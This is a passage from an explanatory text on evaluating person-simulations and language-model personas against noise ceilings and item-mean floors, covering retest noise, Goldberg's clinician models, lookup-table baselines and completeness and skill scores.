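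Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009), in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, had people rate films more than once to measure how much their ratings varied. Repeated ratings from the same person differed by an RMSE of between 0.557 and 0.8156. A system could reach a lower error than this, because the difference between two ratings contains the noise of both. If both ratings are equally noisy, dividing by √2 gives the RMSE of the best predictor, which would be between about 0.39 and 0.58.

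Noise also affects the ratings a system learns from. *Rate it again* (2009) proposed asking users to rate some films a second time and using the new ratings to clean the data, which made the recommendations more accurate. The same might work for a simulation, since a persona built from two rounds of answers should contain less noise than one built from a single round.

Said, Jain and colleagues (2012), in *Users and Noise*, turned the magic barrier into a formula, and Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, set out the derivation again. It starts from the same model as above, with each rating equal to the user's expected rating plus noise. The best system would predict the expected rating every time, so its RMSE would be the standard deviation of the noise:

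magic barrier = √(average noise variance over all users and films)

The estimate of the barrier comes from a study on Moviepilot, a German film site with a scale from 0 to 10. In spring 2011, 306 users gave 6,299 new ratings to films they had already rated. For each film a user re-rated, the method treats the average of the old and new ratings as the user's real opinion and measures how far the two ratings lie from it.

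With only two ratings, this method underestimates the noise. Suppose a user gives a film 6 and later 8. The average is 7, each rating is one point away, and the method gives a noise variance of 1. But the squared difference between two ratings is, on average, twice the noise variance. Here it is 4, so the estimate should be 2. The method therefore halves the noise variance, which makes the barrier about 29% too low. Real changes in taste between the old and new ratings push the estimate the other way, because the method counts them as noise.

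Jasberg and Sizov collected more ratings per person. In their study, 67 people watched trailers and rated five of them five times each, with other trailers in between to make earlier ratings harder to remember. Depending on the trailer, 50% to 90% of people changed their rating at least once. Most of the variation was small, but a few people's ratings varied a lot. The barrier was an RMSE of 0.733.

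That figure is probably too high, because Jasberg and Sizov calculated it from only the 213 of 335 pairs of person and trailer in which the ratings varied. If the other pairs count as having no noise, the barrier falls to about 0.58. Averaging also causes an underestimate, though a smaller one with five ratings than with two, and correcting for it raises the barrier to about 0.65.

They then applied their noise figures to the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict customers' film ratings. The data contained no repeated ratings, so they gave each of the 2.8 million test ratings a noise variance drawn at random from the trailer experiment. The estimated barrier was an RMSE of 0.6687, while the winning entry scored 0.8567, so its error could still have fallen by about 20%. This is a rough estimate, since the 67 people who rated trailers in the experiment may be more or less consistent than Netflix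 customers rating whole films.

The barrier also makes good systems hard to compare. If people answered again, their ratings would change, so every system's score would change a little. Jasberg and Sizov simulated pairs of systems and found that the same gap in quality was harder to detect when both systems were close to the barrier. In a small test, the better of two good systems could therefore easily get the lower score.

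Said and Bellogín say that an error below the barrier probably means the system has overfitted, or learned the noise in its data. Overfitting can explain such an error on ratings the system has already seen. But a model can't have learned the noise in answers to held-out questions, so a score better than the barrier on those questions suggests luck, leaked answers or an overestimated barrier.

### Goldberg's models of clinicians

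A well-known result from psychology seems to show that a model of a person can be more accurate than the person. *Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist had rated 861 psychiatric patients on how likely they were to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using each patient's 11 scores from a long personality questionnaire, the MMPI.

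For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted the clinician's ratings from the 11 scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. He then compared both the ratings and the formula's predictions with those diagnoses. The typical clinician's ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28 and the typical formula's predictions at 0.31, and 25 of the 29 formulas did better than the clinician they were based on. When he fitted the formulas on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% still did better.

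Goldberg's explanation was that clinicians get tired, bored or distracted, so they don't always judge the same profile in the same way. The formula keeps their general strategy and leaves out the slips. The average of all 29 clinicians' ratings gives some support to this. That average correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35, and a model of it did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had presumably already removed most of the slips, so the model had few left to remove.

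Another explanation is that linear formulas are good at this kind of task. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, argued that even linear models with random weights do better than real judges, as long as each score counts in the right direction. If so, a formula could beat a clinician without capturing anything special about the clinician's strategy. The averaged ratings don't rule this out, because they were also closer to a linear formula than the typical clinician's ratings were. Dawes's later paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, adds that the models' correlations in such studies are usually higher than the judges' but still low.

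Whichever explanation is right, Goldberg's contest was about the correct diagnosis, whereas a simulation of a person has to match that person's judgments. A model that is better than a clinician at diagnosis may therefore still be poor at predicting the clinician's ratings. For example, if a tired clinician rates a patient wrongly, a model that doesn't repeat the mistake is more accurate about the diagnosis but less accurate about the clinician's rating.

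### Have models predicted people better than their own earlier answers?

Summing up ten years of research, Goldberg also wrote that a simple linear formula can often predict a judge's responses at about the level of the judge's own reliability, or roughly as well as the judge's earlier answers do. A model could still do better, because a judge with a reliability of 0.64 could in principle be predicted with a correlation of 0.80.

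In his own data, the models' predictions correlated at 0.77 with the typical clinician's ratings. The 29 clinicians rated each profile only once, so we can't tell whether their own earlier ratings would have been better predictors. The task also favoured the models unusually strongly, because they were given exactly the 11 numbers on which the clinicians based their judgments. A simulation that predicts someone's view of immigration from an interview has far less of the information behind that view.

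The trailer experiment allows a more direct comparison. In *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error*, Jasberg and Sizov (2017) used three simple rules to predict the ratings in each round: the person's average rating for the trailer, the person's first rating, and a 3 for everything. The first-rating rule ranged from best to worst of the three, depending on the round. When it was worst, predicting a 3 for everything was more accurate than using people's own earlier ratings. Its best results may come from the first round, where it would be predicting each rating from itself.

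The person's average also did well, but it appears to include the rating it was predicting, which is an unfair advantage. If the noise variance is 1, an average of all five ratings has a squared error of 0.8 for any one of them, which is lower than a perfect predictor's error of 1. An average of the other four would have an error of 1.25, compared with 2 for a single earlier rating, so several earlier answers should beat one even in a fair test.

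The Netflix Prize provides no evidence that a model predicted people's ratings better than their own earlier ratings would. The winner's RMSE of 0.8567 was higher than the largest inconsistency Amatriain and colleagues measured when people rated films again, though the two figures come from different people and films.

These studies show that a person's earlier answers can be beaten as a predictor of their later ones, sometimes by a very crude rule, but they don't show a model doing this with personal information. To test that fairly, researchers would collect the persona and a first set of answers, withhold those answers from the model, and ask the same questions again later. They would then compare how closely the model's predictions and the first answers matched the second answers. On questions where most people give the same answer, they would also need to check that the model did better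 than always guessing that answer, since this guess can itself be more accurate than a person's earlier answer.

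## How well does a prediction do that ignores the person?

A prediction that ignores the person often does about as well as a language model that has a description of them, and sometimes better. One reason is that questions differ in their average answers, so anyone who knows the averages can predict much of what a person will say. The other is that most people are fairly close to the average on most questions, so a prediction that departs from it risks a larger error.

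A formula shows how risky. Suppose a model predicts how far each person's answer to a question will be from the item mean, the average answer across people. Let r be the across-people correlation between its predictions and the answers, and let s be the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the answers. If the model's predictions have the right average, then

model's squared error ÷ item mean's squared error = 1 + s² − 2rs

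The model beats the item mean only if r is larger than s/2. If its predictions vary as much as real people do, s is 1 and r has to exceed 0.5. Zhang and Ma found item-level correlations that were mostly below 0.30. With r at 0.30 and s at 1, the model's squared error is 40% higher than the item mean's, even though its predictions capture some of the real differences between people. Shrinking the predictions towards the average until s equals r would minimize the error, but it would still be only 9% lower than the item mean's.

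Information about a person improves raw agreement only if it changes the prediction. Suppose 70% of people say yes to a question, and some fact about a woman raises her chance of saying no from 30% to 45%. The fact is informative, but the best prediction for her is still yes. A model can do better than always predicting the common answer only if it can identify people who are more likely than not to answer differently.

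### Knowing people in general and knowing one person

Psychologists met this problem in the 1940s and 1950s, when they measured insight into other people by having someone predict how another person would fill in a questionnaire. In *Processes Affecting Scores on "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, Lee Cronbach (1955) showed that such a score mixes four kinds of accuracy, which the invented ratings of Ana, Ben and Cleo can illustrate.

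| Cronbach's component | What the predictor gets right | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | The overall level of the answers | All nine ratings average 4 |
| Stereotype accuracy | Which questions draw higher answers | Meals average 6, organic food 4, the watch 2 |
| Differential elevation | Who gives higher answers in general | Cleo averages 4.3, Ana 3.7 |
| Differential accuracy | Who is unusual on a particular question | Ben is one point above the average for meals and one below it for organic food |

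Differences between questions account for 80% of the variation in these ratings, differences between people's average ratings for 2%, and people's particular tastes for the other 18%. Predicting 6, 4 and 2 for everyone scored so well because it has perfect elevation and stereotype accuracy.

Later work often reduces the four components to two. Jeremy Biesanz (2010), in *The Social Accuracy Model of Interpersonal Perception*, fits an equation of this kind to a judge's predictions for one person across many questions:

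prediction = constant + N × item mean + D × deviation

A person's deviation on an item is their answer minus the item mean. N measures normative accuracy, or how closely the predictions follow the item means. D measures distinctive accuracy, or how closely the predictions follow the person's deviations. Someone who predicts the item mean for everybody has an N of 1 and a D of 0.

Distinctive accuracy and the personalisation gain are related but different. In the example where r is 0.30 and s is 1, D averages about 0.30 across people, but the model scores below the floor because it exaggerates the differences between them. A negative gain therefore shows that the model's predictions, used as they are, are worse than the average, though the model may still have learned something about individuals.

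### Which floor to use

Researchers can compare a simulation with several simple predictions, here listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Prediction | Facts it uses about the target person | Human answers it needs to the target question |
|---|---|---|
| Random answer | None | None |
| Language model with no persona | None | None |
| Item mean or modal answer | None | Other people's |
| Demographic lookup table | A few, such as age and country | Those of other people in the same group |
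| Statistical model, such as a regression | The same few, or more | Those of other people whose facts are also on record |

Lookup tables and regressions use information about the person, so they are not strictly floors. They are a good test for a simulation whose persona contains the same facts. If the persona describes a 50-year-old Spanish woman with a degree, a language model should predict her answers at least as well as a table of how Spanish graduates of about 50 usually answer. For a persona built from a long interview, the table shows how much of the score the researchers could have got from three or four facts alone.

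The ranking of these baselines can change between datasets. A complicated statistical model can fit noise in its data and do worse than a simple lookup table, and a lookup table with very few people in each group can do worse than the overall average.

### Mean, median or mode

Suppose 100 people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 5, and 40 choose 1, 15 choose 2, 10 choose 3, 15 choose 4 and 20 choose 5.

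| Prediction for everyone | Exact match | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mode) | 40% | 1.60 | 5.10 |
| 2 (the median) | 15% | 1.40 | 2.90 |
| 2.6 (the mean) | 0% | 1.46 | 2.54 |

As with one person's varying answers, the best guess is the median for absolute error, the mean for squared error and the mode for exact match. A model that matches 30% of these answers would easily beat the mean, even if the mean is rounded to 3, but would lose to the mode. If a model gives probabilities, the baseline is the share of people who chose each option. For the across-people correlation, the baseline is zero.

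Researchers also have to leave the target person out when they compute the average. Otherwise the prediction contains part of the answer it is meant to predict. With n people, including the target multiplies the squared error by

((n − 1) ÷ n)²

Including a person's own ratings in the average used to predict them makes almost no difference with 1,000 people, but with ten it lowers the squared error by 19%. The averages for Ana, Ben and Cleo included each person's own ratings, and their within-person correlations averaged 0.93. If we predict each person from the other two, the average correlation falls to 0.87 and the squared error more than doubles. The problem is especially serious for lookup tables, because if the data contain only one 50-year-old Spanish graduate, a table that includes her will predict her perfectly.

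If we predict each person's rating from the average of everyone else's, the predictions and the actual ratings on each question correlate at exactly −1 across people, because leaving out a higher rating leaves a lower average. Computing the averages from a separate group of people avoids this and still keeps each person's own rating out of their prediction.

### A lookup table against four language models

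Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared language models with lookup tables and statistical models on two large surveys. They took ten questions from the General Social Survey, asked between 2016 and 2024, on subjects such as happiness, abortion and confidence in banks. They also took 16 questions from the World Values Survey, with respondents in 63 countries. Eleven of those 16 use ten-point scales.

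They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B on about 100 respondents per question. The personas included only demographic facts. For the American survey, these were age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. For the World Values Survey, they were age group, sex, education, type of settlement and country. They used one prompt to get a single answer and another to get a probability for each option. To score exact match, they counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer.

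The researchers built the lookup table from half of the respondents and tested it on people from the other half. For the American survey, it gave the most common answer among people with the same education, race, sex and political views. If fewer than 20 people shared all four, it used only education and race, and if that group was also too small, it used everybody. For the World Values Survey, it used country, education and age group, or country alone if that group was too small.

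| Exact match | General Social Survey, single answer | General Social Survey, probabilities | World Values Survey, single answer | World Values Survey, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 58.3% | 17.0% | 26.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 58.9% | 23.6% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.6% | 50.9% | 17.9% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.9% | 58.2% | 24.9% | 26.7% |
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 58.9% | 38.8% | 38.8% |

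On the American questions, the best models tied with the table. A logistic regression on the demographic facts in the prompts did better than all of them, at 62.2%, while a random forest, a more flexible statistical model, reached 58.3%. Chen and colleagues claim in the heading above these results that the models don't beat any of the simpler predictors, which is slightly too strong, since Sonnet's best score is above the random forest's. The tie also depends on the order of the answer options. Listing them in reverse raised Haiku's score from 58.7% to 60.6%, which would put it ahead of the table but still behind the regression.

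On the World Values Survey, every model was far behind. Judging by the number of options per question, random guessing would match about 15% of the answers, so Haiku's 17.0% is barely better than chance. The figures also exclude unusable replies, which makes some models look better than they are. On this survey, Llama-3.1-8B failed to return usable probabilities 85% of the time, and Haiku 40% of the time.

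Graded scoring makes the gap much smaller. On the World Values questions, the best model missed by 1.83 scale points on average and the table by 1.74, a difference of 5%. The models were often close to the right answer without matching it. The table may also have been at a disadvantage, because it predicts each group's most common answer, which is best for exact match but not for absolute error. A table that predicted medians would probably have widened the gap again.

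The probabilities lead to a similar conclusion. On the American survey, Haiku and Sonnet gave a typical probability of about 43% to the answer people chose, compared with 44% for the table (these are geometric means, calculated from the study's log scores). On the World Values Survey, Sonnet's figure was 15.3% and the table's was 15.7%. The gaps are small, but a model that added useful information about individuals should do better than the table.

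One reason for the deficit is that the models' answers depended far more on demographic facts than people's answers do. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Across seven political groups, from very liberal to very conservative, only 13% to 24% of people have "a great deal" of confidence. With three options, the most common answer must get at least a third of the responses, so "a great deal" isn't the most common in any group. A model that predicts "a great deal" from someone's politics will be wrong at least three times in four.

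The larger Llama model came closer to the table than the smaller one on both surveys, and Sonnet came closer than Haiku on the World Values Survey, but neither the larger Llama model nor Sonnet beat it. As Chen and colleagues say, the results apply only to personas made of demographic facts. A persona with hundreds of the person's own answers might do better, and would then need to be compared with a statistical model given the same answers.

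### Answer frequencies and similar wording

*Probable but Not Valid*, a study of Lithuanian employees, distinguishes two ways a model can predict worse than the average does. It gave 11 facts about each of 100 employees, including age, education and length of service, to 14 language models that return probabilities instead of text. The models forecast each person's answers to 68 questions about work. The baseline was the share of 163 other employees who chose each option.

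All 14 models made worse forecasts than these shares, by 6% to 55%, on a score that gives credit for probability placed near the right option. An even spread of probability over all the options did 42% worse than the shares, so the least accurate model did worse than a forecast that uses no knowledge of people.

Most of the loss came from getting the average wrong. When the researchers replaced each model's individual forecasts with its average forecast, the same for everyone, the results were still 7% to 51% worse than predicting the real shares. The individual forecasts did contain some information about how people differed, with correlations of 0.10 to 0.19 within each question. But by the formula at the start of this section, a correlation of 0.15 can reduce squared error by only about 2%, even if the model has the averages right and shrinks its predictions by the right amount.

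The employees' profiles added little. A regression trained on the other 163 people, with the same 11 facts, beat those people's answer frequencies by only 1.0%. Differences between the questions' averages accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in answers, so people differed a great deal, but age, education and length of service hardly predicted how.

Ordinary chatbots did worse still. The researchers sent 30 of the profiles to each of 31 text-generating models 20 times and used the spread of replies as a forecast. These forecasts were 41% to 104% worse than the other employees' frequencies, mainly because the models gave nearly the same answer every time.

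Another simple baseline uses the wording of the questions. People who agree that automated cars would be useful will probably also say they would like to use one, and a program can detect that the two sentences are similar without knowing anything about cars or people. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, describe earlier work in which Arnulf and colleagues used similarities between the questions' texts to explain 60% to 86% of the variance in answers to a leadership questionnaire.

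They tested whether three language models do better than this on a survey about automated vehicles and another about light electric vehicles. Each model was given 20%, 50% or 80% of a person's answers and predicted the rest. The simple baseline turned every possible answer into a sentence, such as a statement followed by a level of agreement, and picked the sentence closest in meaning to one the person had already endorsed.

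In the survey on automated vehicles, the language models always beat the rival. In the one on light electric vehicles, only Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Luna clearly beat it, and GPT did so only when it was given half of the answers. When the models were given 20%, or about four answers, none of them was clearly better. The data on automated vehicles are public and the data on light electric vehicles are not, so Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl suggest that the models' training data may have included the automated vehicle survey or similar ones.

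Text similarity uses the person's own answers, so it isn't a floor. It tests whether a model has inferred anything about the person beyond recognizing that two questions mean nearly the same thing. It doesn't require answers from other people.

### Is it fair to compare a simulation with other people's answers?

Researchers can compute an item mean only if other people have already answered the question, and they often use simulations to avoid having to ask. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, therefore left majority answers and demographic lookup tables out of their comparisons. They call these "oracle references" because a researcher with a new question would not have the answers needed to build them.

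One study used a language model with no persona as its baseline for predicting the answers of people in a long-running panel of Dutch households. It compared this baseline with personas built from background facts and from answers given before 2023, which it used to predict later answers. With no persona, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of people's answers to the panel's core questions in 2023. With 34 background facts it matched 50.7%, and with the best persona, which added a summary and a selection of the person's earlier answers, it matched 53.1%. The best persona therefore improved accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, and the background facts alone provided more than half of that gain.

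This comparison is fair in that both predictions are available before anyone has answered the question, but it can overstate how much the model has learned about individuals. Any persona from the panel, even the wrong person's, may give the model information about Dutch people in general. In the Lithuanian study, most of the benefit of the profiles came from moving the models' average forecasts closer to the population average. Individual forecasts beat the model's own average forecast in only seven of 14 models, typically by a fraction of a percentage point.

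Chen and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that an accuracy figure for individuals can't be interpreted without comparing it to a simpler predictor fitted to human answers, and that a simulated respondent is worth using only if it beats that predictor. By the study's totals, their lookup table drew on roughly 4,000 real answers to each American question and 45,000 to each World Values question, while the language models saw none. So losing to the table doesn't show that the models would be useless where no survey exists.

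Still, the objection is about what a researcher could use in practice, whereas the item mean is also needed to interpret a score. If a company says that its model predicts how you in particular will answer, the item mean shows how much of the model's accuracy would remain if it made the same predictions for everyone. It does so even if nobody would have had the mean in advance. A researcher who has tested a simulation on many people can calculate it without collecting more data, because they already have those people's answers.

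Even in advance, the item mean is cheaper than the objection suggests. The average of n other people's answers has an expected squared error of

(1 + 1/n) × the error of the true item mean

Averaging ten people's answers to an item is enough to bring the prediction error within 10% of the true item mean's error, and averaging 100 people's answers brings it within 1%. Finding the most common answer can take more people if two options are almost equally popular. The objection is strongest when researchers can't ask even a small group, for instance because the question is about a product that is still secret.

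The right comparison therefore depends on the claim. A model without a persona is a reasonable baseline for a simulation meant to give a rough idea of how people will answer a new question. A simulation claimed to predict individuals should also beat the item mean. When no human answers exist, the best substitute for the item mean is the model's own average over many personas, because comparing against it removes the information personas contain about the population and leaves only the information about each person.

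### When the same number is a ceiling

In some fields, researchers use the average of the other participants' responses to estimate a ceiling. *Controversial Stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) tested nine computer models of how people recognise handwritten digits. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in each of 820 images, many designed to make the models disagree. Each model produced one set of ratings, which the researchers compared with the ratings of all 30 people.

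Because people disagreed, no single set of ratings could match everyone. To find out how well one set could do, Golan and colleagues correlated each person's ratings with the average of the other 29 and took the mean of these correlations. This mean is only a lower bound on the noise ceiling, because the average of 29 people still contains some noise. The upper bound is the highest mean correlation that any single set of ratings could reach with these 30 people. All nine models scored below even the lower bound.

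*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of bounds for judgments of how alike two faces look. It also shows the other participants' average as a predictor alongside the computer models. The 864 participants were split into groups of 12, and everyone in a group judged the same faces, so each average came from only 11 people and was noisier than in the digit study.

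These studies are about human vision in general, so differences between people count as noise. A simulation of one person is supposed to predict those differences. So for a personalised model, the average of the other participants is the floor, even though it is calculated the same way.

Whether we call the other participants' average a ceiling or a floor can reverse the conclusion. In the study by Ahn and colleagues, that average reached 0.415 and the language model reached 0.350. If we treat the average as the noise ceiling, the model achieved 84% of what was possible. If we treat it as the floor, the model did worse than a prediction that ignores the person. A personalised model can exceed even the upper bound, because that bound limits only predictions that are the same for everyone.

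## How can the two limits be combined in one score?

Researchers have two main ways of turning the figures into one score. Normalised accuracy uses only the ceiling, while the share of the gap closed uses both limits:

normalised accuracy = model's accuracy ÷ person's retest agreement

share of the gap closed = (model − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

In the opening example, the woman repeated 80 of her 100 answers, the model matched 72, and the most common answers matched 68. The model's normalised accuracy is therefore 72 ÷ 80, or 0.90. The floor of 68 and the ceiling of 80 are 12 points apart, and the model scored 4 points above the floor, so it closed 4 ÷ 12, or 0.33, of the gap.

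The two scores are far apart because normalised accuracy counts correct answers that the model could have predicted without knowing anything about her. Always giving the most common answer produces a normalised accuracy of 68 ÷ 80, or 0.85. The model's 0.90 is one-third of the way from 0.85 to 1.

| Answers the model matches | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 0.81 | −0.25 |
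| 68 (the floor) | 0.85 | 0 |
| 72 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 80 (her retest) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 84 | 1.05 | 1.33 |

A share of 0 means the model does only as well as the common answer, and a negative share means it does worse. Normalised accuracy can't be negative, and it is 0 only if the model gets every answer wrong, so a model that does worse than the common answer can still score 0.81. On both scales, 1 means the model matches her answers as often as she repeats them. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, the first version of the interview study by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), used normalised accuracy as its main measure.

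Scores above 1 are possible because the best possible accuracy is usually higher than retest agreement. For this woman it could be as high as 88.7%. With that ceiling, the model's score of 0.90 would fall to 0.81, and its share of the gap would fall from 0.33 to 4 ÷ 20.7, or 0.19. The share falls further because the extra 8.7 points raise the ceiling by about a tenth but widen the gap by almost three-quarters.

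### Completeness

Economists use a score of the same form to judge their theories. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, call it completeness:

completeness = (naive error − model's error) ÷ (naive error − irreducible error)

The naive error comes from a crude prediction, such as a random guess. The irreducible error is the error of the best prediction anyone could make from the facts the model uses. Completeness is the model's improvement over the naive prediction as a share of the possible improvement. The 2019 draft, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, explains why accuracy alone isn't enough. An accuracy of 55% would be a striking success at predicting whether a share price will rise or fall, but a very poor result at predicting the motion of the Earth.

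In one application, 179 students in Zurich were given the same 50 lotteries, each with two possible outcomes, and stated the sure amount they considered as good as each lottery. Fudenberg and colleagues tested how well cumulative prospect theory predicts these amounts. In this theory, people misjudge probabilities and treat losses differently from gains.

| Prediction | Mean squared error | Completeness |
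|---|---|---|
| The lottery's expected value (naive) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 68.43 | 92% |
| Students' average answer to each lottery | 65.58 | 100% |

No theory that uses only the prizes and their probabilities could have done much better, even though this theory's error looks large. The theory removed 35.38 of the 38.23 points of error that could be removed.

To estimate the irreducible error, Fudenberg and colleagues built a lookup table with one row per lottery. They divided the answers at random into ten parts, calculated each lottery's average answer from nine parts, and used it to predict the answers in the tenth. They did this ten times, leaving out a different part each time, and averaged the errors. With about 179 answers per lottery, the averages were precise enough that using only 70% of the data barely changed the error (65.68). A machine-learning method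 better suited to small data sets did about as well, with an error of 65.65.

A simulation of one person needs a different ceiling. For each lottery, the lookup table predicts the item mean for every student, and that prediction is the floor for a simulation of one student. A theory can therefore be 92% complete in this sense without predicting any differences between students.

The irreducible error can fall when a model is given more facts. Fudenberg and colleagues also sorted students into three groups by their answers to five lotteries, then predicted their answers to other lotteries from each group's average. The error was 55.45, about ten points lower than with a single average for everyone, although the two figures use slightly different sets of answers. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) notes that errors are "irreducible" only given current models and information, and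 argues that the true limit can't be measured.

A lookup table also needs many answers for each combination of facts. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, says that this rules out most data from outside the laboratory, and that researchers often use a flexible algorithm to approximate the best prediction for such data. If the algorithm falls short of the real limit, the score comes out too high. Long personas also leave too few answers for a lookup table, because no two people share a persona and each row would contain only one person. A retest avoids this problem by measuring how much each person's own answers vary.

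But a retest ceiling changes what a low score means. If completeness is low, a better model could make better predictions from the same facts. If a simulation closes only a third of the gap to a retest ceiling, the model may be using its persona badly, or the persona may lack facts the model would need, and the score doesn't show which.

### Kappa, skill scores and explained variance

Several older statistics have the same form and differ in what they count as 0 and 1.

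| Score | What scores 0 | What scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap closed | The floor | The ceiling |
| Completeness | A naive prediction | The best prediction from the given facts |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement expected by chance | Perfect agreement |
| Brier skill score | A reference forecast, often the overall frequency | A perfect forecast |
| Explained variance ÷ reliability | The item mean | The person's stable value |

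Cohen's kappa, used earlier to measure retest consistency, can also compare a model's answers with a person's. Its zero point is lower than the floor unless the model gives everyone the same answer. Suppose 70% of people say yes to a question, and the model also says yes for 70% of them. Predictions unrelated to the answers would match them 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, so kappa is zero at 58%. A model that matches 65% has a kappa of (65 − 58) ÷ (100 − 58), or 0.17, which looks like modest success even though saying yes for everyone would match 70%.

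Kappa also sets its top at perfect agreement, which noisy answers put out of reach. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) simulated essays with known true scores and added errors to imitate human markers. Even the true scores had a kappa of only 0.89 with the markers' average when the errors had a standard deviation of 2, and 0.80 when it was 3. (These are weighted kappas, which give partial credit for near misses.)

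Skill scores do the same job for forecasts that give probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a yes and the answer, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. The skill score compares it with a reference forecast:

Brier skill score = 1 − (model's Brier score ÷ reference Brier score)

Suppose half of the people say yes to a question with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.5. Overall, 70% say yes, and forecasting 70% for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.21. A model scores 0.19, so its skill score is about 0.10. Even a forecaster who knew everyone's exact probability would score 0.17, a skill score of only about 0.19. The model therefore achieved half of the possible improvement, 0.02 out of 0.04.

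For yes/no questions, a retest is enough to calculate this limit. Someone who says yes with probability p gives two different answers with probability 2p(1 − p), while the best possible Brier score is p(1 − p), exactly half as much. Therefore, if the two answers are independent and the person's probabilities haven't changed,

best possible Brier score = (1 − retest agreement) ÷ 2

For the woman with 80% retest agreement, the limit is 0.10 no matter how her uncertainty is spread over the questions. Asking the model for probabilities therefore gives a single ceiling, while scoring by raw agreement gives only a range.

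For ratings, the matching score is explained variance divided by reliability. Explained variance is the share of the item mean's squared error that the model removes. In the earlier example with a reliability of 0.80, the item mean's error was 5 and the best possible error was 1. A model with an error of 3 explains 2/5 of the variance, or 0.40. Dividing by the reliability gives 0.50, the same as the share of the gap closed:

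(5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.50

Using the retest's own squared error of 2 as the limit would wrongly give 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. Fudenberg and colleagues show that completeness reduces to this kind of ratio whenever the error is squared and the naive prediction is the average.

Reliability has to be estimated from repeated answers. Maier and colleagues describe two common methods. One splits the repetitions into halves, correlates the halves, and corrects for each half having fewer repetitions than the full set. The other takes the variance of people's average answers and subtracts the noise variance left in those averages. For example, if people answer twice, their averages have a variance of 4.5, and the noise in one answer has a variance of 1, the stable variance is 4.5 − 1/2 = 4.

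Some papers divide the squared correlation by reliability instead, which gives the same result only if the predictions have the right average and spread. Suppose predictions correlate at 0.30 with people's answers and vary as much as the answers do. Their squared error is 40% higher than the item mean's, so the explained variance is −0.40. With a reliability of 0.80, the share of the gap closed by the predictions as they are is −0.50. Dividing the squared correlation by reliability gives 0.09 ÷ 0.80, or 0.11, which is the score the predictions could achieve if someone rescaled them first.

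The score also depends on which bound on the noise ceiling is used. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026), which compares computer vision models with people's brain activity, reports a result at 51% of the noise ceiling. That percentage comes from dividing by a lower bound on the ceiling, so correcting the correlation for noise in the brain data gives a smaller figure.

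### Errors in a narrow gap

The share of the gap closed can be very unstable, because it divides one small difference by another. In the next table, two invented models each close 40% of the gap, but the gap is 5 points for one and 30 for the other. Each row shows the share if one of the three figures is wrong by 2 points.

| | Floor 75, model 77, ceiling 80 | Floor 50, model 62, ceiling 80 |
|---|---|---|
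| No error | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Model really 2 points lower | 0 | 0.33 |
| Model really 2 points higher | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Ceiling really 2 points lower | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Ceiling really 2 points higher | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Floor really 2 points lower | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Floor really 2 points higher | 0 | 0.36 |

In the narrow gap, an error of 2 points in the model's accuracy can move the score from 0.40 to either 0 or 0.80. Two errors together can move it further. If the model is really at 79 and the ceiling at 78, the score is 1.33. Errors in the ceiling don't cancel out either. Moving the ceiling down or up by 2 points gives scores of 0.67 and 0.29, which average 0.48 instead of 0.40.

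Normalised accuracy is much steadier. In the narrow gap it is 77 ÷ 80, or 0.96, and an error of 2 points in the model's accuracy or the ceiling only moves it between 0.94 and 0.99. But the floor also scores 0.94, so the score is steady because it gives every model a large amount of credit.

Fudenberg and colleagues asked people to type strings of eight heads and tails that would look like the tosses of a fair coin, then predicted the eighth entry from the first seven. Forecasting 50% every time gives a squared error of 0.25. A theory of how people misunderstand chance had an error of 0.2492, and the lookup table had 0.2441. The theory reduced the error by 0.0008 out of a possible 0.0059, so it is 14% complete.

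The standard error of the theory's result was 0.0007, almost as large as the improvement. Changing the result by one standard error in either direction would move completeness to about 2% or 25%. Fudenberg and colleagues correctly describe their standard errors as small relative to the prediction errors, but completeness depends on the differences between prediction errors, which are far smaller.

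The ceiling also changed in a second analysis, which used only each person's first 25 strings and put back the people who had been excluded for repeating the same string too often. The theory's error hardly changed, at 0.2491, but the lookup table's error fell to 0.2326. The gap between the baseline and the ceiling almost tripled, so completeness dropped from 14% to 5%. Someone who saw only the percentages might think the theory had predicted worse.

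### Averaging over people and questions

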